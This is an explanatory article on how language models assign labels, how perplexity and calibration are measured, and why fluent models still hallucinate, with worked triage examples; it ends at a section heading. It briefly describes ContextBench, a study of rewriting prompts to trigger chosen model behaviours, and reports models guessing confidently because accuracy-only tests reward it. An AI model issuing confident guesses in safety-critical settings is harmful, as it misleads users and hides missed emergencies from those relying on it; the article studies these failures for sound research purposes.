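# Fluency and Reliability of Large Language Models in Safety-Critical Classification

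## How a language model assigns a label, and how its confidence is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and almost everything they write is grammatical and easy to follow. Organisations also use these models to sort cases into fixed categories. For example, a model may label a patient's account of symptoms as urgent or not urgent, or a message as dangerous or harmless. This task is called safety-critical classification when some wrong labels can cause serious harm.

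Good writing is weak evidence that a person knows the subject, and readers may make the same inference about a language model. Whether that inference holds depends on how often the model's labels are right and whether its confidence in them matches that rate. Measuring either requires knowing how the model assigns a label.

### Prediction, base models and post-training

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. After the words "so long and thanks for", their illustration gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with the remainder going to less likely words. To write, the program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes a fresh set of probabilities for the word after that. (Strictly, the unit is a token,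 which is a word or a piece of one.)

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the program predicts each successive token in an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely. The result is a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats a base model as an approximation of the distribution of its training text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this procedure favours predictable, coherent text, but nothing in it forces the text to be true.

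A base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers put it through post-training. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages. Instruction tuning continues the prediction training on instructions paired with suitable responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses to the same instruction, from which a person or another model has chosen one, and makes the chosen response more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives the model problems with a clear right answer, such as mathematics problems, and rewards correct solutions. Models trained this way often write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls these steps chains of thought, and attributes a growing share of recent gains in capability to post-training and to extra computation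 at the time of use.

### Two meanings of fluency

"Fluent" can mean that a model finds a text easy to predict, or that a person finds it natural to read. The statistical meaning has an exact measure. Take a text of *n* tokens, look up the probability that the model gave to each token in view of the ones before it, and average the negative logarithms. This is the cross-entropy, *H*, and perplexity is the same quantity on another scale:

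$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{H} = P(w_1,\dots,w_n)^{-1/n}$$

Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a value of 2.8 means that predicting each token was, on average, as hard as choosing among slightly fewer than three equally likely tokens.

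Researchers use perplexity both to compare models and to compare texts, and the two uses are easy to confuse. When models are tested on the same text, the one with the lower perplexity predicts it better. Jurafsky and Martin warn that this comparison is safe only between models that divide text into tokens in the same way, since perplexity depends on the number of tokens. When one model is used to compare texts, the text with the lower perplexity is more predictable. Only the comparison of texts measures how fluent a piece of writing is.

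Perceived fluency covers grammar, spelling, word choice and coherence, and in ordinary use also an assured tone. Researchers measure it by asking readers to rate the text.

The two meanings can agree closely. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tests methods that rewrite part of a prompt to trigger a chosen behaviour in a model while keeping the wording natural. It uses cross-entropy as an automatic measure of naturalness. To check this measure, the researchers had five people rate 80 rewritten sentences, 20 from each of four methods, from 0 (completely unnatural) to 5 (perfectly natural). The raters agreed well with one another, and the rank correlation between their average rating and negative cross-entropy was 0.94.

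That figure is very high, partly because the sample varied so widely in quality. Three of the four methods swap individual tokens, which can produce nonsense such as "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache," a sentence from the same task. Almost any sensible measure can roughly rank a sample that ranges from nonsense to polished prose. The result is much weaker evidence that a measure can rank two well-written sentences, which is the usual task with a modern model. Graham and colleagues also caution that very low cross-entropy often indicates mere repetition, so they kept only texts within a middle range. They cite earlier work in which most automatic measures of this type tracked human judgement poorly.

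Neither meaning depends on whether a statement is true. Given the same description of symptoms, "These symptoms suggest a strained muscle" is equally grammatical and equally predictable whether the patient has a strained muscle or a heart attack.

### From text to label, and from label to confidence

A program that predicts tokens can classify because a label is one token or a few. In the simplest case, Jurafsky and Martin give the model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The more probable word is the label. For an emergency line, the candidates might be "urgent" and "routine".

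"True", "TRUE" and "True" with a space in front may be separate tokens, which splits the label's probability among them. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) describes a standard remedy of adding up the probabilities of all the common variants before comparing labels.

Most users never see these probabilities. The model writes an answer, perhaps after a page of reasoning, and a person or a script extracts the label. A developer can also give the model the same case several times. The answers may differ because the program draws its tokens at random, so the developer takes a majority vote.

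Each labelling method suggests its own measure of confidence. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 confidence methods on medical consultations and sorts them into three families, which correspond to the following signals.

- Token-probability confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the label it outputs. If "urgent" gets 0.7 and "routine" 0.3, the confidence is 0.7.
- Agreement confidence is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. Seven "urgent" out of ten is again 0.7.
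- Stated confidence is whatever the model writes when a user asks how sure it is, such as "90%" or "fairly certain".

Token probability is a better measure of confidence for classification than for open questions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) observe in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a single token can carry the whole answer to a multiple-choice question, whereas the same answer to an open question can use different tokens, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". For open questions they therefore sample many answers, group them by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the confidence. With fixed labels, the answers are already grouped. But once a model has written a paragraph of reasoning that concludes "so this is routine", the token "routine" is nearly certain to follow, and its probability reflects the paragraph more than the case.

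Papers also draw the borders between these families differently. A popular method, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads off the probability of the token "True". *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* classifies this as stated confidence, although the number is a token probability. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "token probability" for the average of the digits that the model might write as its confidence, weighted by their probabilities, and "self-consistency" for the average confidence that the model stated in the samples that gave the winning answer. Under the definitions above, both are refinements of stated confidence. Results about "token probability" from different papers may therefore have no bearing on each other.

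The signals also differ in how finely they can distinguish cases. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), a study of models that mark students' answers, took five samples per answer. All five agreed in 89.5% of cases, four in 6.1% and three in 4.5%, so agreement took only three values. Stated and token-probability confidence can take any value, but 86% of the values lay above 0.8. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a script could extract a stated confidence for only 3 of 50 competition mathematics problems. That study found none of the signals it compared reliable enough to be used alone to decide when a model should abstain, that is, decline to answer or pass the case to a person.

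### Calibration and discrimination

*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) defines a two-class classifier as calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability *s* of being positive, a share *s* are positive. For example, 70% of the cases to which a calibrated classifier gives a probability of 0.7 are positive.

$$P(Y = + \mid f(X) = s) = s$$

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. The survey reproduces a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little low. Calibration is a property of a long series of forecasts, not of a single one. A classifier is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its share of correct answers.

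The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Sort the *N* answers into groups *B*<sub>k</sub> of similar confidence, often ten bands of equal width, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to group size. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) writes it this way, together with the Brier score, in which *u*<sub>i</sub> is the confidence in answer *i* and *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

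$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k}\frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_k)-\text{conf}(B_k)\bigr|, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(u_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both the calibration error and the Brier score. The calibration error depends on the choice of bands, since wide bands let errors in opposite directions cancel and narrow ones may hold too few cases to estimate a frequency. The Brier score needs no bands, but it has two versions. Brier's original formula ranges from 0 to 2, and many authors now halve it.

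Discrimination is a separate property that concerns only the ranking of cases by confidence. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) describes it as the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties broken at random. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. "Positive" can mean either a true emergency or a correct answer, so readers have to check which is meant.

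The table applies these measures to ten invented calls to an emergency line, two of which are emergencies. Three imaginary classifiers each assign a probability that a call is an emergency, and label it as one if the probability exceeds 50%.

| | Truth | Underconfident classifier | Base-rate classifier | Overconfident classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call 1 | emergency | 60% | 20% | 99% |
| Call 2 | emergency | 60% | 20% | 1% |
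| Calls 3 to 10, each | no emergency | 40% | 20% | 1% |
| Accuracy | | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Expected calibration error | | 0.40 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| AUROC, emergencies over other calls | | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The underconfident classifier labels every call correctly but is badly calibrated. It assigns a 60% probability of an emergency to calls that are always emergencies and 40% to calls that never are, so it is off by 40 points in both cases. The base-rate classifier is perfectly calibrated because it assigns 20% to every call and 20% of the calls are emergencies, but it is useless for distinguishing emergencies from other calls. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about text. By their measure of calibration, a model that assigns equal probability to every possible string is perfectly calibrated without any knowledge of the language.

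Yet the two classifiers have the same Brier score, 0.16. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that the score is the sum of a calibration loss and a refinement loss. Refinement loss comes from giving the same probability to cases that belong to different classes. The underconfident classifier's score is all calibration loss, and the base-rate classifier's is all refinement loss. With enough past cases, a developer can learn a correction that turns 60% into 100% and 40% into 0%, but no correction can separate calls that all received 20%.

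The overconfident classifier has the best Brier score of the three, but it labels a real emergency as a non-emergency with 99% confidence. It is equally confident in its nine correct answers, so a rule that sent low-confidence cases to a person would not have caught the mistake.

Many studies check only whether a model's confidence in the label it chose matches its accuracy. Silva Filho and colleagues call this confidence calibration and describe it as a weak notion. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to all its answers, half of which are "emergency" and half "no emergency". If the "emergency" answers are right 60% of the time and the "no emergency" answers are always right, overall accuracy is 80% and the calibration looks perfect, even though 80% is too high for the first label and too low for the second.

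### What a miss costs

Accuracy counts all errors equally, which is rarely appropriate when some errors injure people. For example, 1,000 emergency calls might include 100 true emergencies.

| | Missed emergencies | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 40 | 20 | 94% | 60% | 2.2% |
| Classifier B | 5 | 95 | 90% | 95% | 10.6% |

Recall is the share of true emergencies that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless calls that it wrongly flags. Classifier A is more accurate than Classifier B but leaves 40 people without help. A program that never flagged anything would match Classifier B's accuracy of 90%, but its recall would be zero. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, noted that a standard learning method of the time often produced classifiers that behaved this way when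 one class was rare, and called them useless if failing to recognise the rare class is a serious error.

A proper comparison of the classifiers has to weight each kind of error. If a miss counts 19 times as much as a false alarm, Classifier A's weighted total is 40 × 19 + 20 = 780 and Classifier B's is 5 × 19 + 95 = 190. B has the lower total as long as a miss counts at least a little over twice as much as a false alarm.

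The same prices determine when to flag a single call. Elkan's rule is to choose the label with the lowest expected cost, even if another label is more probable. He gives the example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment which is most likely legitimate. If a call has probability *p* of being an emergency, dismissing it costs 19*p* on average and flagging it costs 1 − *p*. Flagging is cheaper once *p* exceeds the threshold that *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) writes out in general form:

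$$T = \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}} = \frac{1}{1+19} = 5\%$$

So a dispatcher using a 5% threshold should flag a call that is 94% likely to be harmless. A model that only writes "not an emergency" does not give the dispatcher enough information, because it could write that whether the probability of an emergency is 1% or 45%. Agreement among five samples is not much better. The share of samples that answer "emergency" cannot fall between 0 and 20%, so the only way to approximate a 5% threshold is to flag the call if any sample answers "emergency".

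The threshold also changes how the classifiers compare on the ten calls in the earlier table. At 5%, the underconfident and base-rate classifiers flag everything and produce 8 false alarms each. The overconfident classifier, which had the best Brier score, misses one emergency, which is as bad as 19 false alarms. The ranking changes because, as *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) explains, accuracy measures a classifier at one fixed threshold and the Brier score measures it over a mixture of thresholds. Neither necessarily reflects the right threshold for a particular job, which depends on how bad each kind of error is.

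*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) stresses that the user of a calibrated classifier knows how to move the threshold if the seriousness of each kind of error or the proportion of positive cases changes. Elkan worked out how to adjust the probabilities for a new proportion, assuming that emergencies and harmless calls each look the same as before. Suppose a model is calibrated on a line where 10% of calls are emergencies, then used on one where only 2% are. A call that it scores at 20% now has a true probability of about 4.4%, just under the 5% threshold.

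*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* notes that, for one fixed threshold, the probabilities need to be right only at the threshold, and that elsewhere cases need only fall on the correct side of it. At a threshold of 5%, a model that reports 60% when the true rate is 95% does no harm because both are above it, but one that reports 2% when the true rate is 10% dismisses cases it should flag. If this happens to 100 of the 1,000 calls, ten emergencies go unanswered, for a loss of 190, compared with 90 for flagging the whole group. The mistake adds only 0.008 to the expected calibration error.

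## Theory: why a model can write well and still be wrong

Developers often use perplexity to choose between versions of a model, because it is easy to compute when no better measure of performance is available. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved that this can select the less accurate version. Their proofs concern perplexity on the correct answer, which is either the string the model should have copied or the label it should have given. This measure is much closer to accuracy than perplexity on general text is, yet it can still favour the less accurate version. Low perplexity on unrelated text therefore does not guarantee accurate labels.

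### A confident error in a long answer

One of their results concerns a copying task. The model receives a string of zeros and ones, followed by a stop symbol, and has to write the string out again. If it can copy one very long string correctly and confidently, then there is another string of the same length that it copies wrongly, and its perplexity on the two strings is almost the same.

The proof uses a continuity property that Pasten and colleagues established in 2025 for a broad class of Transformers, the design behind most current language models. If two inputs of equal length end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of the others, the model's output probabilities are nearly identical for both. Flipping one bit in a long enough string that the model copies well changes only a tiny fraction of the input, so the model writes out the original string again. The copy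 is wrong at the flipped position, but a single error barely affects perplexity because perplexity averages over all positions.

Suppose the model gives every correct bit of a 1,000-bit string a probability of 0.99. Its perplexity is 1.010. After the flip, it still gives 0.99 to 999 correct bits but only 0.01 to the flipped one, and its perplexity rises to 1.015. Training minimises perplexity, so the error produces very little pressure to correct it. Veličković and colleagues prove that, if the model copies the original string perfectly, this pressure vanishes as the strings get longer.

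The theorem assumes that the model always writes the most probable symbol and that it can confidently copy every prefix of some infinite string. A similar result holds when the model draws symbols at random, as long as random slips are unlikely over the whole length. The theorem shows that a troublesome string exists beyond some length, which could be very large, but it doesn't estimate how common such strings are.

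The researchers tested for the effect in a small Transformer they had trained to copy up to 16 bits, and in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. They compared a string of zeros with the same string ending in a one. As the strings grew, the probability of copying the final one fell sharply, while the perplexities of the two strings converged. The results for Gemma were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of the line too early.

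A label on its own is too short for averaging to hide a mistake. But if a model writes a 300-word assessment of a patient and concludes "routine" when it should have concluded "urgent", that word hardly affects the perplexity of the whole text. Changing one word in a medical record can also reverse the correct label, yet by continuity it would barely change the model's probabilities if the record were long enough. The theorem does not establish whether real records are that long.

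### Confidence and accuracy in a single label

To study perplexity without the averaging, Veličković and colleagues analysed a classifier with two labels. It is right in a share *a* of cases and always has the same confidence *c* in the label it chooses. It therefore gives the correct label a probability of *c* when it is right and 1 − *c* when it is wrong. The logarithm of its perplexity is

$$H = -a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

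The table works out this formula for two pairs of classifiers. In both pairs, the less accurate classifier has the lower perplexity.

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, less accurate | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| Pair 1, more accurate | 85% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Pair 2, less accurate | 85% | 80% | 0.43 |
| Pair 2, more accurate | 90% | 60% | 0.55 |

In the first pair, the more accurate classifier scores worse because it is overconfident. Raising confidence from 80% to 99% reduces the log-perplexity of a correct answer by only 0.21, but increases that of a wrong answer from 1.6 to 4.6. A classifier with 99% confidence needs about 89.3% accuracy to match the score of 0.50, so one with accuracy between 80% and 89.3% would score worse despite being more accurate. In the second pair, the more accurate classifier scores worse because it is underconfident. A classifier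 with 80% confidence would score better than it even at 77% accuracy.

For any given accuracy, log-perplexity is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. A classifier that is right 85% of the time has a log-perplexity of at least 0.42. Miscalibration adds 0.28 if its confidence is 99%, but only 0.01 if its confidence is 80%. Log-perplexity therefore reflects both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart, as the Brier score does.

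Whether this is a defect depends on how the user acts on the output. Someone who sees only the labels should prefer the classifier that is right 85% of the time to the one that is right 80% of the time. But the classifier with the lower perplexity is safer for a dispatcher who flags any call with at least a 5% chance of being an emergency. If each classifier is wrong equally often whichever label it gives, 20% of the calls that the 80% classifier labels harmless are emergencies. It assigns those calls a 20% chance of being an emergency, so the dispatcher flags them all. The 85% classifier is overconfident and assigns only a 1% chance to the calls it labels harmless, so the dispatcher dismisses them, although 15% are emergencies.

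Real models do not have the same confidence in every answer, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They trained a small Transformer on strings of up to 16 bits to decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones, a task known as parity. They saved the model every 100 steps over 5,000 steps and tested each saved version on new strings of the same lengths as the training strings and on strings of 128 bits.

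On familiar lengths, the correlation between log-perplexity and micro-F1 (which equals accuracy when each case has exactly one label) was −0.94, so versions with lower perplexity were nearly always better. On the 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive. The most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident. This is evidence that perplexity can stop tracking accuracy when new cases differ from the training data. It comes from one artificial task, on which Transformers are known to generalize poorly to longer inputs, and from saved versions of a single training run, so it gives little idea of how often this happens in practice.

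### Generating text and judging whether it is valid

Perplexity can fail to reveal a model's errors, and a separate line of theory explains why models make some of them. It traces these errors to pretraining itself, even when the training text contains no false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A model that predicts text well should assign probability to sentences like this, because people write many of them. But when the model makes one up, it will almost always be false. Researchers call a plausible but false statement a hallucination.

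Kalai, Nachum and colleagues generalised the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026; preprint September 2025). They relate generating text to the yes-or-no question of whether a text is valid.

Consider a finite set of plausible texts, some valid (*V*) and the rest errors (*E*). All the training text is valid. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a text from *E*. Now build a test in which half the items come from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Use the model as a classifier by calling a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The share of test items that this rule misclassifies is err<sub>iiv</sub>, for "is it valid". The theorem is

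$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The proof considers the rule's two kinds of mistake separately. One kind is calling an error valid, which happens when the model generates that error with a probability above the threshold of 1/|*E*|. Each such error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so these errors contribute at least twice as much to err as to err<sub>iiv</sub>.

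The rule also rejects valid texts that get a low probability. Suppose such texts make up 30% of real text, and so 15% of the test. If the model is calibrated in the sense the theorem requires, low-probability texts also make up about 30% of what it generates. Only a small part of that 30% can be valid, because there are at most |*V*| valid texts, each with a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so their combined probability is at most |*V*|/|*E*|. The rest must be errors. The model's error rate is therefore again at least twice the misclassification rate, less |*V*|/|*E*| and an allowance for imperfect calibration, δ.

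δ is the gap between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in reality. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because it rewards accurate probabilities. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but its δ is large if real text usually contains an answer.

Calibration in this sense concerns the probabilities of whole texts, or of the facts in them, not the confidence attached to a label. So the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper is not an argument against calibrated confidence in medical or security labels. They also distinguish this kind of calibration from token-by-token calibration. Older models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated token by token but still wrote mostly gibberish.

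### Why models learn grammar but not birthdays

The bound can be very close to the model's actual error rate. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. No date's probability is above it, so the rule rejects every date and δ is zero. The rule misclassifies only the true date, which makes up half the test, so err<sub>iiv</sub> is 50%. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

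To extend this to many people, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's estimate that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthdays appear only once. If we removed a random statement, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining text didn't include that person's birthday. So about 20% of new birthday statements will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated model generates such statements about as often as they occur in real text, and nearly all of the ones it generates are wrong.

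The theorem for this case assumes that each fact is random and unrelated to the others, and it counts "I don't know" as valid. Writing sr for the share of one-off facts and *N* for the number of training examples, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here |*E*<sub>c</sub>| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, which is 364 for a birthday. With sr at 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million. The simpler statement that a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong is an approximation for very large collections of text.

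Grammar is different because the same rules recur in millions of sentences. A model that has learned the rules can tell "How can I help?" from "How kan eye help?", even in sentences it has never seen. Its err<sub>iiv</sub> for such mistakes is close to zero, so the theorem predicts no minimum error rate. Learning one person's birthday, by contrast, gives no information about anyone else's. The same training can therefore produce a model that writes grammatical sentences with wrong details.

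Medical urgency lies somewhere between arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, and systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes about systematic facts. The link between chest pain and heart attacks appears many times in training data, while an unusual combination of symptoms or a local hospital's rules might appear once or never. By this reasoning, errors should be more common in rare cases, but the theorem gives no rate for them because urgency is not an arbitrary fact.

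One-off facts are also only one source of error. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. They attribute the error to the model representing text as tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Models have also been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, which the theorem does not predict, because most publications appear many times online.

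Kalai and Vempala's original bound assumes that there are many more possible falsehoods than facts, and that after training no unseen statement is much more likely than the others to be true or to appear. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the assumption about how often statements appear, the error term grows with the amount of training text until the bound guarantees nothing. When Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the weights on one-off facts and miscalibration varied considerably with the model and the data, so they used the bound only as a qualitative guide. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that the conditions of such theorems have to be checked for each model and query.

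### Why the bound weakens with two or three labels

The general bound is of little use when there are only a few fixed labels, as is usually the case in safety classification. With two labels, one right and one wrong, |*V*|/|*E*| and the threshold are both 1. No probability exceeds 1, so the rule rejects both labels and misclassifies half the test. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1 − 0 = 0 for every model, whether it is always right or always wrong.

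With three labels, |*V*|/|*E*| is one half. A model that guesses at random is wrong two thirds of the time, but the bound guarantees only an error rate of at least one half. If "I don't know" also counts as a valid answer, |*V*|/|*E*| rises to 1 and the guaranteed minimum error rate for this model falls to zero.

Kalai and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem for questions with *C* options and exactly one right answer:

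$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}$$

Here opt is the lowest misclassification rate on the validity test that any model of the same family can achieve with a single threshold. The theorem needs no assumption about calibration. The factor multiplying opt is 1 for two labels and 4/3 for three, and it approaches 2 as the number of labels grows.

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses a random threshold between 0 and 1, so a label with a probability of 0.7 has a 70% chance of being above it. On average, rejected right answers add err/2 to the misclassification rate, and accepted wrong answers add at most err/(2(*C* − 1)). With two labels, the total is exactly err, and generating an answer is no harder than judging one, because rejecting one label means accepting the other.

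The researchers' example is a model that predicts each word from only the two before it. When it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind", it can use only the words "out of". It cannot distinguish this sentence from the same one beginning with "He", so across the two it must be wrong at least half the time. A triage model has the same problem if it cannot use the detail that separates two cases. But nobody knows the value of opt for real triage models, so the theorem cannot replace a test on labelled cases.

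Two related results are less discouraging for classification than for open-ended writing. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) studies a trade-off between avoiding invalid text and producing the full range of valid text. A classifier produces only a few labels, so it doesn't have to cover that range. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* also cites a proof that hallucinations cannot be detected automatically if the detector learns only from correct examples, but can be if it also learns from expert-labelled examples of errors. An organisation can collect such examples by reviewing its past cases.

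### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

The theorems about pretraining do not imply that a finished product has to make things up. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and otherwise write "I don't know". It would make no errors, but it would predict text poorly. They argue that errors persist after post-training partly because developers choose models by their scores on tests that reward guessing.

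Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining however small *p* is. Nine of the ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but under its instructions an honest "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

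On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

If each wrong answer lost one point, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5. When the researchers told both models that only right answers would count, so they should guess when unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's earlier lead came from guessing more often.

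By Elkan's rule of lowest expected cost, if a wrong answer costs *L* points and "I don't know" scores zero, a model should answer only when

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 3 makes the threshold 75%, and a penalty of 9 makes it 90%. In triage, "I don't know" would usually mean passing the case to a nurse or doctor. A test that measures only accuracy gives a model no credit for doing so.

### What happens when the penalty is stated

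Test designers have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose also telling the model the penalty, which they call an open rubric. They tried this on SimpleQA in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The instructions offered partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentives as a penalty for errors. For example, 75% credit for abstaining corresponds to a penalty of 3.

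The experiment also tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answered each question twice, then submitted the first answer if it judged the two consistent and abstained otherwise. Each cell in the table shows the average score without this check, followed by the score with it.

| | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Accuracy, scoring stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
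| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The consistency check reduced wrong answers but lowered every model's ordinary accuracy. When the instructions stated how answers would be scored, it improved every score. The accuracy gains are partly due to the experiment's design, however, because when the instructions said never to abstain, the researchers replaced the check with a procedure in which the model picked the better of its two answers.

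Without the check, stating the penalty also raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, and the models abstained more as the penalty increased. But they still abstained far too rarely. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

Studies on harder questions found a weaker response. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty on difficult academic tests and found that models kept answering while their average scores became sharply negative. Telling the models to use their stated confidence to decide whether to abstain did not solve the problem. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models in what it calls a "penalty-blind" study, which included medical exam questions. One version of its instructions deducted 100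 points for a wrong answer, so answering made sense only above 99% confidence.

The models seem to have some usable information about their own uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the confidence of Gemma 3 27B closely tracked its error rate and predicted when it would abstain. Without a threshold in its instructions, the model was more likely to abstain than to answer only when its confidence was below about 39%. That would be too low even if the penalty for a wrong answer were 1, which calls for a threshold of 50%.

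A developer can instead collect the model's confidence and apply the threshold separately. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that this improved scores in earlier work where stated penalties had hardly changed how often models abstained. It also cites evidence that an explicit instruction to abstain, or an added "Unknown" option, can matter more than the size of the penalty. The improved scores are a reason to keep the threshold outside the model in safety-critical work, although the approach depends on how reliable the model's confidence is.

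Wei Xing, an assistant professor, raised a commercial objection in the Live Science essay *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. Xing argues that users want confident answers to any question, and that checking whether a model is certain enough to answer takes more computation than guessing. On this view, better tests would not change the business incentives behind consumer chatbots.

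Kalai and colleagues accept that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. Under their proposal, a model need not abstain often in every setting, because the instructions can call for a best guess when errors do little harm. Xing's objection is also weaker for an ambulance service than for a consumer chatbot. The service can set one threshold for all its calls, and it has good reason to pay for extra computation if that prevents missed emergencies.

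## Comparisons between models: do better text predictors classify better?

Veličković and colleagues proved that perplexity can favour the less accurate of two models, but their proof does not show how often this happens. Other researchers have measured how well many models predict text and how well they perform on other tasks. Text prediction and task performance often improve together, most reliably among models trained on the same text.

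### Models trained on the same text

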